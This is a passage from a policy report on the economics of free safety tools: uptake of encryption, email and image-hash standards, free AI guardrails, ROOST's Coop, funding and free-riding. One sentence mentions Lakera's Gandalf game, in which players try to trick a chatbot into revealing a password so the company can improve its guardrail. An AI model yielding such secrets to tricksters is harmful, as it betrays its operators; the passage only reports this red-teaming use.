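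Before the rule, ignoring the list was free, so all three sites would have ignored it. A simpler tool would help keep the second site available in the UK if it brought the cost of adopting the list below $5,000. Only a larger or more certain penalty would change what the third site does, and if the expected fine rose to $70,000, the site would block UK users instead of adopting the list.

Sites have left the UK under other parts of the same law. The law firm Reed Smith's timeline, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, records that the pornography site First Time Videos paid an £80,000 fine over its age checks and then blocked UK users. For a British victim of image abuse, blocking is a poor substitute for adoption because, although people she knows in the UK are less likely to come across the picture, the site can still show it to everyone else.

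The early results are encouraging but limited. Ofcom has not said how many services "several" means, or how many of the 25 would have joined anyway, and some of those installing the list had not finished. A US law requiring platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours also took effect in May 2026, giving international services another reason to act at the same time.

Enforcement against child abuse images offers some support for the idea that the legal duty made the difference. The matching tool PhotoDNA was already 15 years old in 2024, but two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, deployed hash matching only after the regulator Ofcom raised serious concerns about their compliance. A third, Transfer.it, did so in 2026, within about five months of hearing from Ofcom. After such a long delay, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

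### Conditions for uptake

The table sets these histories against five conditions that might explain them.

| Case | Benefit to the firm that acts | Automation | On by default | Pressure from a gatekeeper | Legal duty | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | Moderate, and higher once browsers showed warnings | Yes | At many hosting companies | Browsers | No | 762 million sites by 2025 |
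| DNSSEC in .com | Very small | At a few registrars | Rarely | No | No | About 1% in 2017, still under 10% |
| DNSSEC in .nl and .se | A discount on every name | At large registrars | At large registrars | No | No | About half by 2017 |
| DMARC before the 2024 rule | Small for most senders | Little | No | Weak | Rarely | About 27% in 2023 |
| DMARC after the rule | Mail gets delivered | Some | Rarely | Google and Yahoo, later Microsoft | Rarely | About 48% in 2025, mostly without a strict policy |
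| StopNCII before Ofcom's rule | Mainly reputation | Matching, but not installation | No | No | No | About 15 platforms in 2025 |
| StopNCII after the rule | Avoiding fines | Matching, but not installation | No | No | In the UK | Several of 25 high-risk services |

When firms gained little from adopting free security, few did so until someone gave them a stronger reason. Browser makers displayed a warning, the Dutch and Swedish registries offered a discount, Google and Yahoo threatened not to deliver mail, and Ofcom used fines. Gordon and Loeb's model would predict this, since a lower price doesn't make a firm take other people's losses into account.

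Automation and defaults overcome a different obstacle, which is that many owners would accept protection but won't spend an afternoon setting it up. Let's Encrypt and the DNSSEC discounts both reached large numbers of small owners through a few hosts and registrars. If a hosting company spends $200,000 to automate the work for a million sites, it pays 20 cents a site and saves the two million hours that owners would use if each spent two hours on it. Small AI developers also rely on hosts and model providers, so a guardrail that a cloud platform switches on for everyone could reach far more of them than the same guardrail offered as a download. But the default has to suit most users. A certificate rarely breaks a website, but a guardrail that blocks ordinary biology questions would soon lead teachers to ask how to turn it off.

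No single condition appears in every success. Let's Encrypt spread without a legal duty, and the discounts worked without a threat. A legal duty worked on sites that faced no pressure from a gatekeeper and had little reputation to lose, but only if they wanted to keep their British users.

The order of events also mattered. Thompson and colleagues write that today's high level of encryption makes stronger browser warnings possible. If Chrome had put a warning in front of every unencrypted site in 2015, users would have met it on more than half of the pages they opened, and many small owners would have had to pay to remove it. Similarly, Ofcom could point to a working database when it wrote its code. A free tool that few firms adopt may therefore still be worth funding if a gatekeeper or regulator intends to require it later, because the tool makes that requirement practical to impose.

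Seven rows are far too few to establish which conditions are necessary. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the seven rows cover only four tools, so rows about the same tool are not independent evidence. Several conditions also arrived together. Let's Encrypt was free and automatic from its first day, so its growth alone can't show how a free but manual version would have done, and StartCom is only one example of a free but manual service. The uptake figures also count different things (websites, domain names, email domains and platforms). Finally, these cases are well known partly because their results were striking, while many free tools that nobody adopted have left no figures to study.

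Comparing similar firms that face different rules would provide better evidence. A registry could offer a discount to randomly chosen registrars a year before the rest. Ofcom's threshold allows another comparison, because a high-risk social network with 710,000 monthly UK users falls under the hash-matching measure while one with 690,000 may not. If Ofcom published how many services on each side of the threshold use StopNCII, researchers could estimate how much of the uptake the rule caused.

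## Do small AI developers use free safety tools?

Some small teams use free safety tools, but there is too little public evidence to tell how many. The clearest example is a messaging company with six reviewers. Interviews suggest that many developers leave at least part of the safety work to the company that made their model. That can be reasonable for a business of five people, because a tool that is free to download may cost tens of thousands of dollars a year to run.

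### What counts as use

The strongest evidence that a company uses a tool is that the tool runs in its live product and changes what happens there. If the homework company named its guardrail and published how many messages the guardrail blocked last month, outsiders would know that the company had installed it and left it on.

A scan of public code is the next best method. A researcher can search code-sharing sites for projects that load a guardrail library, then check whether the program ever calls it. This applies the same test to thousands of projects and doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But a scan would miss the homework company, which keeps its code private. Many public projects are also coursework or demonstrations that never had users, so their guardrails may protect nobody.

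Surveys reach private companies, but the results depend on who answers and how they understand the question. For example, a developer who sent a chatbot ten rude messages before launch can truthfully say that the company tests for safety.

Download counts are the weakest evidence of use. Many companies automatically reinstall their software and run tests whenever someone changes the code. A company that makes 20 changes a day and tests each one on three machines would download a guardrail library 1,320 times over 22 working days, even if the guardrail never reached a customer. Students, researchers and people who quickly give up on the library add to the total. Downloads can also undercount use, since a company may download a model once and copy it to 50 servers, and a hosted service needs no download. For libraries, the overcount is probably larger than the undercount, because trying a tool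 is much easier than keeping it running. Counts of web certificates also overstated use, since many owners obtained one and never used it.

### What developers say they do

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build products on models that others trained. They interviewed 18 developers and analysed 16 of the interviews, surveyed 86 developers, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses.

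Five of the 16 interviewees worked at small firms, three at medium-sized ones, seven at large ones, and one on an open-source project. The researchers contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 13 turned up, and the other five were personal contacts. People who will spend an hour talking about safety probably care about it more than most, so the study may overstate how careful developers are.

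| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Survey respondents who rated it very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 78% | 32% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 87% | 50% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 87% | 2% |
| Risky content in the data used to adapt the model | 7 | 97% | 8% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 81% | 31% |
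| Malicious use | 5 | 87% | 28% |

The incident shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several failures. Developers gave irresponsible use the lowest average importance score in the survey, though it played a part in almost a third of the incidents. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse, which may be right, but the database holds only cases that people outside the company noticed and reported. Outsiders rarely see flaws in training data, so the small share of incidents involving them doesn't prove that developers were wrong to worry about them. Half of the incidents were reliability failures, such as self-driving cars running red lights, which a content filter would not have prevented.

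Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested their models for safety, and 83% of survey respondents said they did so regularly or as a priority when they were worried about the model's behaviour. This testing can be minimal. One interviewee, a developer at a large company, picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Others had experts help them write the test questions.

Seven interviewees filtered their models' inputs or outputs. One used simple text patterns to remove private information, and another had filters for inappropriate content. The only ready-made guardrail that Gao and colleagues mention is Llama Guard, which Meta provides for free, and the developer who named it worked at a medium-sized company. The 86 survey responses don't show how common filtering is because the survey didn't ask about it. To keep the survey short, the researchers included only practices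 that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, and filtering was one person short of that threshold.

Eight interviewees relied on their models' developers to follow safe practices, often because those companies had a good reputation. Some of the eight may also be among the seven who filtered, so fewer than 15 of the 16 may have had some protection.

Small firms can do careful work when a failure would spoil their own product. One small company building speech recognition for children in several rural areas worked with local organisations to collect recordings of different accents, then used them to improve the model. Its customers would have noticed at once if the product failed to recognise their speech.

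Asked what got in the way, 83% of respondents agreed that they lacked staff and 74% that they lacked money and time. A developer at a small company said in an interview, "we don't have a big budget". But 86% also said they lacked technical knowledge and 84% complained of poor documentation, and making tools free fixes neither problem. These percentages can't show which obstacle matters most, because most respondents agreed with each item on the list. The lowest figure was 64%, for the claim that safety measures make a product slower or less accurate.

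In *How to build child safety capability without starting from scratch*, Potapov, a vice president of the Tech Coalition, also blames a lack of capacity. She writes that she rarely hears companies say they don't care about child safety, but companies that don't care would have little reason to call her.

### Who runs Coop and Osprey

ROOST lists three organisations that use its review console, Coop, in production: Kyodo, Notion and Musubi. Notion is a large software company that was already a customer of Cove, the product that became Coop, according to the Institute of Global Politics' *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey*. Musubi sells a hosted version of Coop to companies that don't want to run their own. Only Kyodo is clearly a small team that chose the tool for its own users. The list may undercount Coop's users, because anyone can run open-source code without telling its maker, and organisations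 have to ask to be listed.

The figures for Osprey, ROOST's tool for applying rules to live activity, mostly describe large platforms. Shen writes in *Osprey 1.1.0* that it handles more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as Bluesky and Discord. An earlier ROOST post, *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, reports more than 45 million a day at Bluesky alone, along with over 100,000 enforcement actions. A hundred small companies with 10,000 events a day each would add only a million to the 50 million total, so that total can't show whether small companies use Osprey.

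Kyodo runs a messaging app whose users have sent over 700 million messages in two years. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), the company had built its own review system. That system could group reports only by user and had no queues, and the backlog kept growing. The team first rebuilt it to imitate Coop's design, then tried Coop itself and switched within two weeks.

Kyodo now pays $260 a month for the servers. ROOST says this is 60% less than the alternatives, which implies they would cost about $650 a month. Six reviewers use the console. In one week they reviewed roughly 5,600 cases, and the system handled 99 cases automatically because they matched known chatbots. In under two weeks, Kyodo sent 19 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

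ROOST says that Kyodo would otherwise have missed those 19 threats. It doesn't say how many reports Kyodo sent before, when staff had to file each one by hand, so we don't know how large the improvement was. Some improvement is plausible, since Kyodo's chief executive called the manual process "absolutely horrible". Although this is a success story from the tool's maker, it is better evidence of use than a download count, because Coop is running in a live product and staff are acting on what it shows them.

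The installation was difficult. Coop's documentation was incomplete at the time, and volunteers had to help Kyodo read error logs, fix faults and reduce the system's storage use. ROOST also arranged a working session with NCMEC so that Kyodo's reports would be useful to investigators. That kind of help is hard to give to everyone. If 1,000 small companies each needed ten hours of it, providing it would take about five people working full time for a year.

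Kyodo's 60% saving is smaller than the 95% that ROOST reports for an unnamed adopter with tens of millions of users. One likely reason is that commercial suppliers often charge by volume, while the cost of running Coop depends on the servers. If so, the largest platforms would save the most, although they were also best able to pay.

### Pathways and Thorn

The Tech Coalition runs a programme called Pathways for companies that are not members. Participants get consultations, written guidance and talks with experts, and can apply for a free licence to use PhotoDNA, the software that recognises known abuse images. The programme is free but requires participants to put in time, according to the *Pathways* page. It is open to companies that host users' content or messages. The homework company would probably qualify because pupils upload photographs, but a small developer that only adapts models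 and sells them to other firms might not.

The Tech Coalition counted 67 participating companies for 2025 in its *2025 Year in review* and 80 in its later *2025 Transparency report*. In July 2026, NCMEC (2026) put the number that had ever taken part at "more than 80". Unless the two organisations count differently, few companies can have joined in the first half of 2026. Taking part can mean anything from attending an online talk to rebuilding a detection system. It is hard to say whether 80 is high or low without knowing how many companies could have joined.

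In a Pathways pilot, Wizz, a social app for young people, added detection tools, set up reporting to NCMEC and updated its safety standards. The most relevant participant here is Stability AI, which develops image-generating models. Its head of integrity operations told the Tech Coalition that Pathways confirmed the approach it was already taking and helped it prepare its first transparency report. This suggests that the programme improved an existing effort rather than starting a new one.

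Wizz, Stability AI and four other participants became full members of the coalition in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* puts the minimum membership fee at $10,000. These six therefore spent more after receiving free help, which is the opposite of crowding out. But they were probably the most eager participants and might have joined without the free help.

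A PhotoDNA licence is free and, according to the Tech Coalition, usually takes about a week to get. Connecting such a tool to a company's own systems takes longer. The coalition held an event in 2026 to help companies with this, and one group worked on Lantern, the coalition's exchange of warnings about offenders. The Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* reports that nine companies took part in that group. Three of them used Lantern's automatic connection for the first time, and five more completed some of the steps. A five-person company with a product to run is unlikely to find this work easy if companies with specialists and organisers in the room need an event to get started.

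The nonprofit Thorn charges companies for its detection products. Thorn's *2025 Impact* reports that 86 companies used them in 2025, 43% more than the year before. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026) gives the same number for January to June 2026, but the number of files checked rose from 415 billion in all of 2025 to nearly 1.1 trillion in those six months. A few large customers could account for most of that rise, so neither the company count nor the file count is a good guide to what small developers do.

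Thorn's paid products and the free Pathways programme have therefore attracted about the same number of companies, though the comparison is rough because one is software and the other is mostly advice. The Tech Coalition's *Driving industry impact* allows a closer comparison. Of the 57 coalition members that answered its 2025 survey, 21 used Thorn's image fingerprints and 13 used PDQ, a free system from Meta. PhotoDNA, which is also free, was the most popular, with 37. Many members use more than one system, and 17 have built their own. Price clearly doesn't decide which systems these companies use, though most of them are bigger than the homework company and can afford to pay for support.

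### What a free tool costs five people

Suppose the homework company installs Coop along with a free guardrail and a hash list for uploaded photographs, and has someone check everything the guardrail flags. No source gives the installation time for this combination, but a fair stand-in is the StopNCII list, which took OnlyFans 80 hours to connect and four or five hours a month to maintain. Kyodo's server bill gives an estimate of the hosting cost, though a smaller company might pay less.

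In the earlier example with 100,000 messages a month, an ordinary guardrail flagged 6,045, nearly all wrongly, and a more accurate one flagged 190. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and a reviewer $25, each flag takes a minute to check, and a lawyer charges $6,000 to write a procedure for handling illegal images. The second column of figures is for the more accurate guardrail. The last column is for a much simpler setup, where the company sends text to a free hosted filter and automatically blocks whatever it flags.

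| First-year cost | Console and ordinary guardrail | Console and more accurate guardrail | Hosted text filter, no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | $8,000 | $8,000 | $1,600 |
| Upkeep | $5,400 | $5,400 | $1,200 |
| Hosting | $3,120 | $3,120 | $0 |
| Checking flagged messages | $30,225 | $950 | $0 |
| Legal procedure | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Total | $52,745 | $23,470 | $2,800, plus lost customers |

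The company has $150,000 in assets. If a tool cuts the chance of a ruinous incident from 0.4 to 0.2, it saves the owners an expected $30,000, so they will not pay more than that to install and run it. They would turn down the first arrangement even though all the software is free, but would accept the second even if it prevented no more harm.

Most of the difference comes from false alarms. If AI coding tools cut installation time by 90%, the first arrangement would still cost $45,545. A funder who wants small companies to use a guardrail may do more good by reducing its false alarms than by making it easier to install. If the ordinary guardrail would wrongly flag fewer than 6% of homework questions, the first column overstates the cost of review. But Kyodo's workload suggests review is expensive in practice too. At a minute a case, its 5,600 cases a week would take 93 hours. At $20 an hour,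 reviewers would cost about $8,000 a month, roughly 30 times as much as the servers.

Under the third arrangement, pupils bear the consequences of the filter's mistakes, even though the arrangement looks like a bargain. With a 6% false-alarm rate, a pupil who asks 20 ordinary questions in an evening has a 71% chance of having at least one blocked. Some schools would complain and some might leave. At $3,000 of profit per school, the filter would still be worthwhile to the owners unless it drove away more than nine schools. A pupil in distress would get a refusal, and nobody at the company would know that she had asked.

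Safety checks also make users wait. If each check takes half a second, the chatbot's 1.2 million messages a year add up to about 167 hours of waiting. A pupil wouldn't mind half a second, but a guardrail that took five seconds to reason about each message could make the chatbot feel broken.

Legal duties give small companies a reason not to look for child abuse material. US law requires online services to report any they find, but not to search for it. A company that reports material must also keep it for a year, a period that Tech Policy Press notes is new. A company that never checks its uploads is less likely to find anything, so it may never have to set up secure storage, train staff to file reports or ask them to look at the images. Coop can fill in and send the report, but the company still has the other work to do once a free tool finds material.

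All of this is harder on small companies because much of the cost is the same whatever their size. If the homework company has 2,000 pupils, an $8,000 installation costs $4 per pupil. A platform with 20 million users could spend ten times as much and pay less than half a cent per user.

### When somebody else does the filtering

A company can install no safety tools and still have some protection, because most closed models that developers reach over the internet come with built-in filters. If the homework company's provider already blocks requests for cruel messages, a second filter with the same rule would add cost and false alarms but very little safety. The eight interviewees who trusted their model's maker may have reasoned this way. A large provider has specialists and sees attacks on thousands of customers, not only those on the homework company.

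This makes counts of installed tools a poor guide to how safe small companies' products are. A code scan would record the homework company as having no guardrail, even if the provider was stopping most of the harm. Testing live products would be more informative. A researcher could have doctors write 50 questions about eating, put them to 200 small companies' chatbots, and count the dangerous answers. Asking each company which tools it runs would then show whether the ones with their own guardrails do better. OpenAI could also use its own records to report what share of its small business customers use its free moderation endpoint. The figures from ROOST, the Tech Coalition and Thorn don't measure how safe these chatbots are or how many of those customers use the endpoint.

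The provider's filters still leave gaps. Since the provider may not know that the user is a child, it might allow a strict diet plan that would suit only an adult under a doctor's care. It can't decide whether to tell the school about a message it blocks. It may also never see a photograph that one pupil sends to another through the homework company's own servers.

Developers who download an open model get less help. Gao and colleagues describe Hugging Face as the largest and least restrictive place to get one, with over a million models and datasets. One interviewee recommended inspecting a model's files by hand for malicious code. Four interviewees trusted popular models, libraries and datasets to be sound. Popularity is some evidence that code works, because other users would have complained if it didn't, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe for children, since most people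 use it for something else.

Other companies have begun to fill some of these gaps by adding safety tools to services that developers already use. In the first half of 2026, the moderation company Hive added Thorn's grooming detection, which looks for signs that an adult is winning a child's trust to abuse them. Hive's customers can use this without setting up another tool, and may not appear among Thorn's 86 customers. ROOST points companies that don't want to run their own servers to Musubi's hosted version of Coop. For the homework company, a hosted console would remove the server bill and much of the engineering, but the company would have to pay Musubi's fee. Someone would still have to read the flagged messages, which accounted for more than half of the cost in the first arrangement.

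## Who pays for free safety tools, and what do they get?

Even if the homework company gets its guardrail and review console for free, somebody has to pay engineers to write and repair them. Selling the tools could cover that cost, but the most profitable price would be too high for many small developers.

### Why ordinary prices exclude small firms

Suppose 1,000 developers could use a new guardrail. It is worth $8,000 a year to 500 of them and $2,000 a year to the other 500, and an extra copy costs the seller nothing.

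| Price | Developers who buy | Seller's revenue | Value lost by developers who go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 500 | $4 million | $1 million |
| $2,000 | 1,000 | $2 million | $0 |
| Free | 1,000 | $0 | $0 |

A seller that must charge everyone the same price will charge $8,000. Half of the developers then go without, and $1 million of value is lost each year even though supplying them would cost nothing. Cutting the price to $2,000 would halve the seller's revenue, which might then not cover the cost of writing the software.

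Charging each developer exactly what the guardrail is worth to it would bring in $5 million and exclude nobody. But the seller can't observe those values, and a large developer would pose as a small one to get a lower price. Offering a limited free version beside the paid one, known as freemium, partly solves this. Say a free version with a low cap on messages is worth $1,800 to a small developer but only $200 to a large one, whose traffic would soon hit the cap. The seller then has to lower the full price to $7,800, because at $8,000 a large developer would do better with the free version. The seller earns $3.9 million, $100,000 less than before, and small developers get back $900,000 of the $1 million in value they had lost. If 13 of them grow into paying customers, the seller earns more than before.

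The result depends on the free version's cap. If the free version had no cap and was worth $2,000 to every developer, the full price would have to fall to $6,000 and the seller would lose $1 million a year. To recover that, the seller would need 167 small developers, a third of the total, to upgrade. So a company that gives away a tool with generous limits probably expects to gain in some other way.

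### Why companies give tools away

Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, explained in its 2019 IPO prospectus why it offers a free service. Free customers advertise the service, attract developers, and expose Cloudflare to new threats early, which helps it protect paying customers. The prospectus is better evidence of motive than a press release because a company can be sued over false statements in it. Lakera, an AI security company, collected attacks more directly, through a free online game called Gandalf in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. It used their attempts to improve its commercial guardrail.

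OpenAI gives a different reason for keeping its moderation endpoint free. Its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says that automated moderation helps platforms enforce their policies and eases the work of human moderators. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists higher limits for developers who spend more, which suggests a commercial benefit too. Developers can also request moderation scores in the same call that generates an answer, as OpenAI's guide describes, but only if they use OpenAI's models to generate it. The free filter probably makes the paid models more attractive, though OpenAI does not give this as its reason.

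OpenAI probably doesn't offer the moderation endpoint to collect data on attacks. It neither trains on nor retains the content that developers send for moderation, whereas by default it keeps logs of ordinary chatbot requests for up to 30 days. It is giving up the kind of information that Cloudflare told investors it valued.

OpenAI's motive for releasing gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to identify. Anyone can run the model without an OpenAI account, so it brings in no customers directly. OpenAI may gain influence over how other firms write and apply safety policies, because the model applies a written policy much as OpenAI's internal system does.

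Free tools can also support a company's position with lawmakers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) proposed changes to American child protection rules in April, after the company consulted two state attorneys general, among others. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presented the company's free classifier for abuse images as building on that blueprint. It is only an inference that OpenAI meant the tool to win favour with regulators. However, a free classifier would make it easier for lawmakers to demand detection from everyone, including OpenAI's rivals.

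Companies that sell something used alongside a guardrail have a simpler reason to give one away. NVIDIA, which sells the chips that AI models run on, gives away guardrail software called NeMo Guardrails. Guardrails also need computing power, so a chip maker stands to gain when more firms use them to check messages. Mistral, a French company that sells AI models, has released its Shieldstral safety model openly. Cautious customers may be more willing to buy a model if a filter for it already exists. Both explanations are inferences from what the companies sell.

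Discord and Roblox had already built tools for their own platforms, so giving away copies cost them little. In Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, said that after Discord lost access to a supplier, it had to build safety systems that Snap, Reddit and others had already built. ROOST's partners agreed to use its tools and contribute code back, so Discord can benefit from others' repairs to Osprey. In ROOST's announcement of the donation, posted by the Institute of Global Politics, Discord's Savannah Badalich said that safety tools should be "a shared foundation" rather than a competitive advantage, a position that is easier to take on a review tool than on a feature that attracts users.

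| Free tool | What is documented | What the giver probably gains (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's free plan | Free customers attract others and reveal new threats early | Little left to infer |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Limits rise with spending; content is not kept or used for training | More demand for its paid models |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | Anyone can run it without an account | Influence over other firms' safety practices |
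| Roblox's voice classifier | Roblox co-chairs ROOST's technical advisory committee | Outside improvements, and credit with parents and regulators |
| Discord's Osprey | Partners contribute code back | Lower maintenance costs |
| Mistral's Shieldstral | Mistral released it openly | Customers more willing to buy its models |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA gives the software away and sells chips | More demand for computing |

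A company's motive affects how long its tool is likely to stay free. Discord needs Osprey for its own platform, so it would have to maintain something like it anyway. A company that gives away a filter to win customers may lose interest once it has them, or once a rival's filter becomes the standard.

### What free users go without

The differences between the free and paid versions of a tool can matter much more than the difference in price. OpenAI applies the same moderation model and data rules to every account, and only the usage limits differ. The free tier allows 250 requests a minute and the highest tier allows 5,000. There is also a limit on tokens, which is 10,000 a minute on the free tier and 500,000 on the highest. If an average check takes 200 tokens, the homework company can make only 50 checks a minute on the free tier, a fifth of the advertised number of requests.

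Free users also have to keep up with the supplier's changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that developers who rely on its exact scores may need to recalibrate. This will be harder for companies that have no engineer to spare.

A customer who pays for Musubi's hosted version of Coop mainly buys labour, but has to trust another company with flagged messages. According to ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*, the free code includes a complete record of who decided what. Suppliers of other software often charge extra for such records.

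Microsoft's cloud email shows how harmful that practice can be. Until 2023, all customers got basic activity records, but only those on the most expensive plans could see when somebody had opened particular messages. In June 2023, the US State Department used these records to discover that Chinese hackers were reading its officials' email. Victims on cheaper plans didn't have the records, so they couldn't detect the hackers the same way. After criticism from the US government, Microsoft extended many of the records to all customers at no extra charge.

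| Tool | Free or basic version | Paid version | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 250 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute | Up to 5,000 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute, for heavy spenders on other models | Volume |
| Coop | Runs on the user's servers, with help from volunteers | Musubi runs it | Labour and support |
| Microsoft's email records before the change | Basic activity, normally kept for 90 days | Which messages somebody opened, kept for a year | The ability to detect a break-in |

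Small users are exposed from the first day if a free tool lacks a security record, whereas a cap on volume leaves them with the same protection as large users until they grow.

Charging for essential protection can leave the riskiest users least protected, because a firm's willingness to pay reflects only its own losses. Suppose each of the 500 small developers in the pricing example also causes $6,000 a year of harm to outsiders that the guardrail would prevent. The $8,000 price then costs society $4 million a year instead of $1 million. Limited liability makes this worse, since a firm with few assets has less to protect.

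But small firms are not always the riskiest. A platform with 20 million users and a mediocre filter may do more harm than 500 small companies with none, and some sites that profit from abuse would refuse even a free filter. The evidence from child protection is also ambiguous. ROOST reports that a small group of companies files the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. It partly blames classifiers that have often been "prohibitively expensive", and warns that without better tools, stricter rules could be ones only established companies can meet. But the providers that report little or nothing could also have few users, or prefer not to look for abuse.

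Some developers cannot use a safety tool even when it is free. OpenAI approves an organisation for its abuse-image classifier only if the organisation can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. This condition is sensible given what the images show, but it excludes the developers with the least safety staff. Coop, another free tool, supplies software for reviewing and reporting, so it can help a developer meet the condition if the developer has someone to review the images.

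### How Cove became Coop

ROOST tries to solve the pricing problem by raising money from companies and charities and charging users nothing. It launched at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, after development at Columbia University. Platformer reported initial funding of $27 million, while *Launching ROOST*, by founding president François, gives $28 million. ROOST later counted $28.5 million including gifts in kind, which may explain part of the difference.

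Four of the founding partners are companies: Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. The rest are philanthropies, including the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the entities of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. François says the philanthropies aim to address "a market failure around safety technology" and stresses that ROOST is not a corporate membership organisation. This should make it easier for ROOST to build tools that its corporate partners don't need, although they still supply money and technical advice.

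ROOST did not write its review console from scratch. A startup had built a moderation product called Cove and sold it as a hosted service. In July 2025, ROOST bought the technology using donors' money, with free legal help from the law firm Perkins Coie. "Acquiring the code was the easy part," according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Cove ran on Amazon's cloud and depended on a particular commercial data service. To let others run it, engineers had to do the following:

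- replace the Amazon services with software that runs on any server
- add free alternatives to the commercial data service
- turn a system that served many customers at once into one that a single organisation could install
- write instructions for people who had never seen the code.

The first free version came out in February 2026, about seven months after the purchase. More than 50 people have since contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews.

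The economist Michael Kremer proposed a similar arrangement for inventions in *Patent Buyouts* (1998). A government would hold an auction to find out what a patent was worth, then buy it and let everyone use the invention. In the pricing example, a funder could make the guardrail free by paying the seller the $4 million a year it would have earned, and developers would get $5 million of value from it. Buying a finished product also reduces the risk of paying for something nobody wants. Cove, for example, already had customers such as Notion. And startups may be more willing to build safety tools if they expect a funder might buy them.

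A buyout pays for work already done, but software needs repairs for as long as anyone uses it. Spread over four years, $28 million would give ROOST about $7 million a year for all its projects. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, warns that neglected open-source components can spread flaws into many products, and that small developers and nonprofits may lack the skills to adapt free tools. She suggests ROOST could offer training, grants or technical support, all of which would add to its yearly costs.

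Partners can cover some of those costs with labour. In 2026, ROOST agreed to develop safety tools with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. According to ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026), the work will focus first on young people who turn to chatbots for friendship and emotional support, a group that almost none of the existing tools were designed for. The homework company could use such tools but is unlikely ever to pay for the research behind them.

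### Akrites and the software underneath

Free safety tools are built on other free software. Coop, for example, can store its data in PostgreSQL, a database that thousands of other products also use. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and AI has greatly increased the number of flaws reported to them. Poireault (2026) writes in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70. Many reports are correct, but checking them and fixing the flaws still takes time. The head of Endor Labs, a security company, said that developers had fixed fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months.

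The Linux Foundation (2026) announced a joint effort called Akrites on 25 June. Its founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, along with banks, telecoms companies and security firms. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, is supplying seed money. Akrites is meant to work in these steps:

1. Its platform collects reports and uses AI models to find duplicates and draft repairs.
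2. Engineers from the member companies work on the flaws in confidence.
3. They pass the repair to the project's own maintainers, who decide how to apply it.
4. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites maintains it as a last resort.

The last step matters because a repair is useless if nobody has the authority or the time to release it. It is also the most open-ended commitment, because an abandoned package will still need repairs long after a company's one-year donation of an engineer ends.

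Each Akrites member must provide between one and ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on which of three tiers it chooses (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). With 20 members, that means at least 20 engineers, who would cost $4 million a year at $200,000 each, before any fees. Akrites had received thousands of reports by August, and its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, estimated that 30% were duplicates. If each report took two hours to check, catching the duplicates automatically would save maintainers 600 hours per 1,000 reports.

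Companies can have their own reasons to pay for repairs that everyone gets. Amazon Web Services said it wanted to secure the projects its customers depend on, and JPMorganChase wanted repairs to reach working systems before attackers could exploit the flaws. Both have so much at stake that they may gain from contributing even if others don't, like the large firm in Varian's total-effort case. Each membership tier also has its own benefits. Engineers who handle confidential reports will presumably learn of some flaws before the public does, which would make membership partly a club good, though the Linux Foundation does not list early warning as a benefit.

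Akrites competes with other projects for money and engineers. Poireault counts at least five industry projects with similar aims, all announced within about two months. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched one called Lightwell, Chainguard launched another called Athena, and all three companies also joined Akrites. The US government's own programme, Gold Eagle, is meant to become a clearinghouse for reports of flaws. Several coordinators could test different methods, but they might also send duplicate reports to maintainers who are already overworked.

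### Why funders free-ride on each other

Companies that could help fund free safety tools can use them without paying. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among ROOST's partners at launch, yet they may use its code on the same terms as the companies that paid. Meta has still contributed, since ROOST's Coop tool connects to hash-matching software that Meta wrote and released for free.

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian analysed such gifts in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). In their model, each donor divides its money between its own consumption and a public good, treating everyone else's gifts as fixed. It cares about the total supply of the good, not who paid for it.

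Take two funders with $3 million each. If x is what a funder keeps for its other work and G is the total in a shared fund for safety tools, let the funder's benefit be

ln G + ln x

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra dollar adds less benefit than the one before. A funder stops giving when another dollar would do as much good in its own budget, which happens when G equals x. Each gives $1 million, keeps $2 million, and the fund reaches $2 million. Both would be better off if each gave $1.5 million, but neither will do so alone, because it would bear the full cost of the extra gift and share the benefit.

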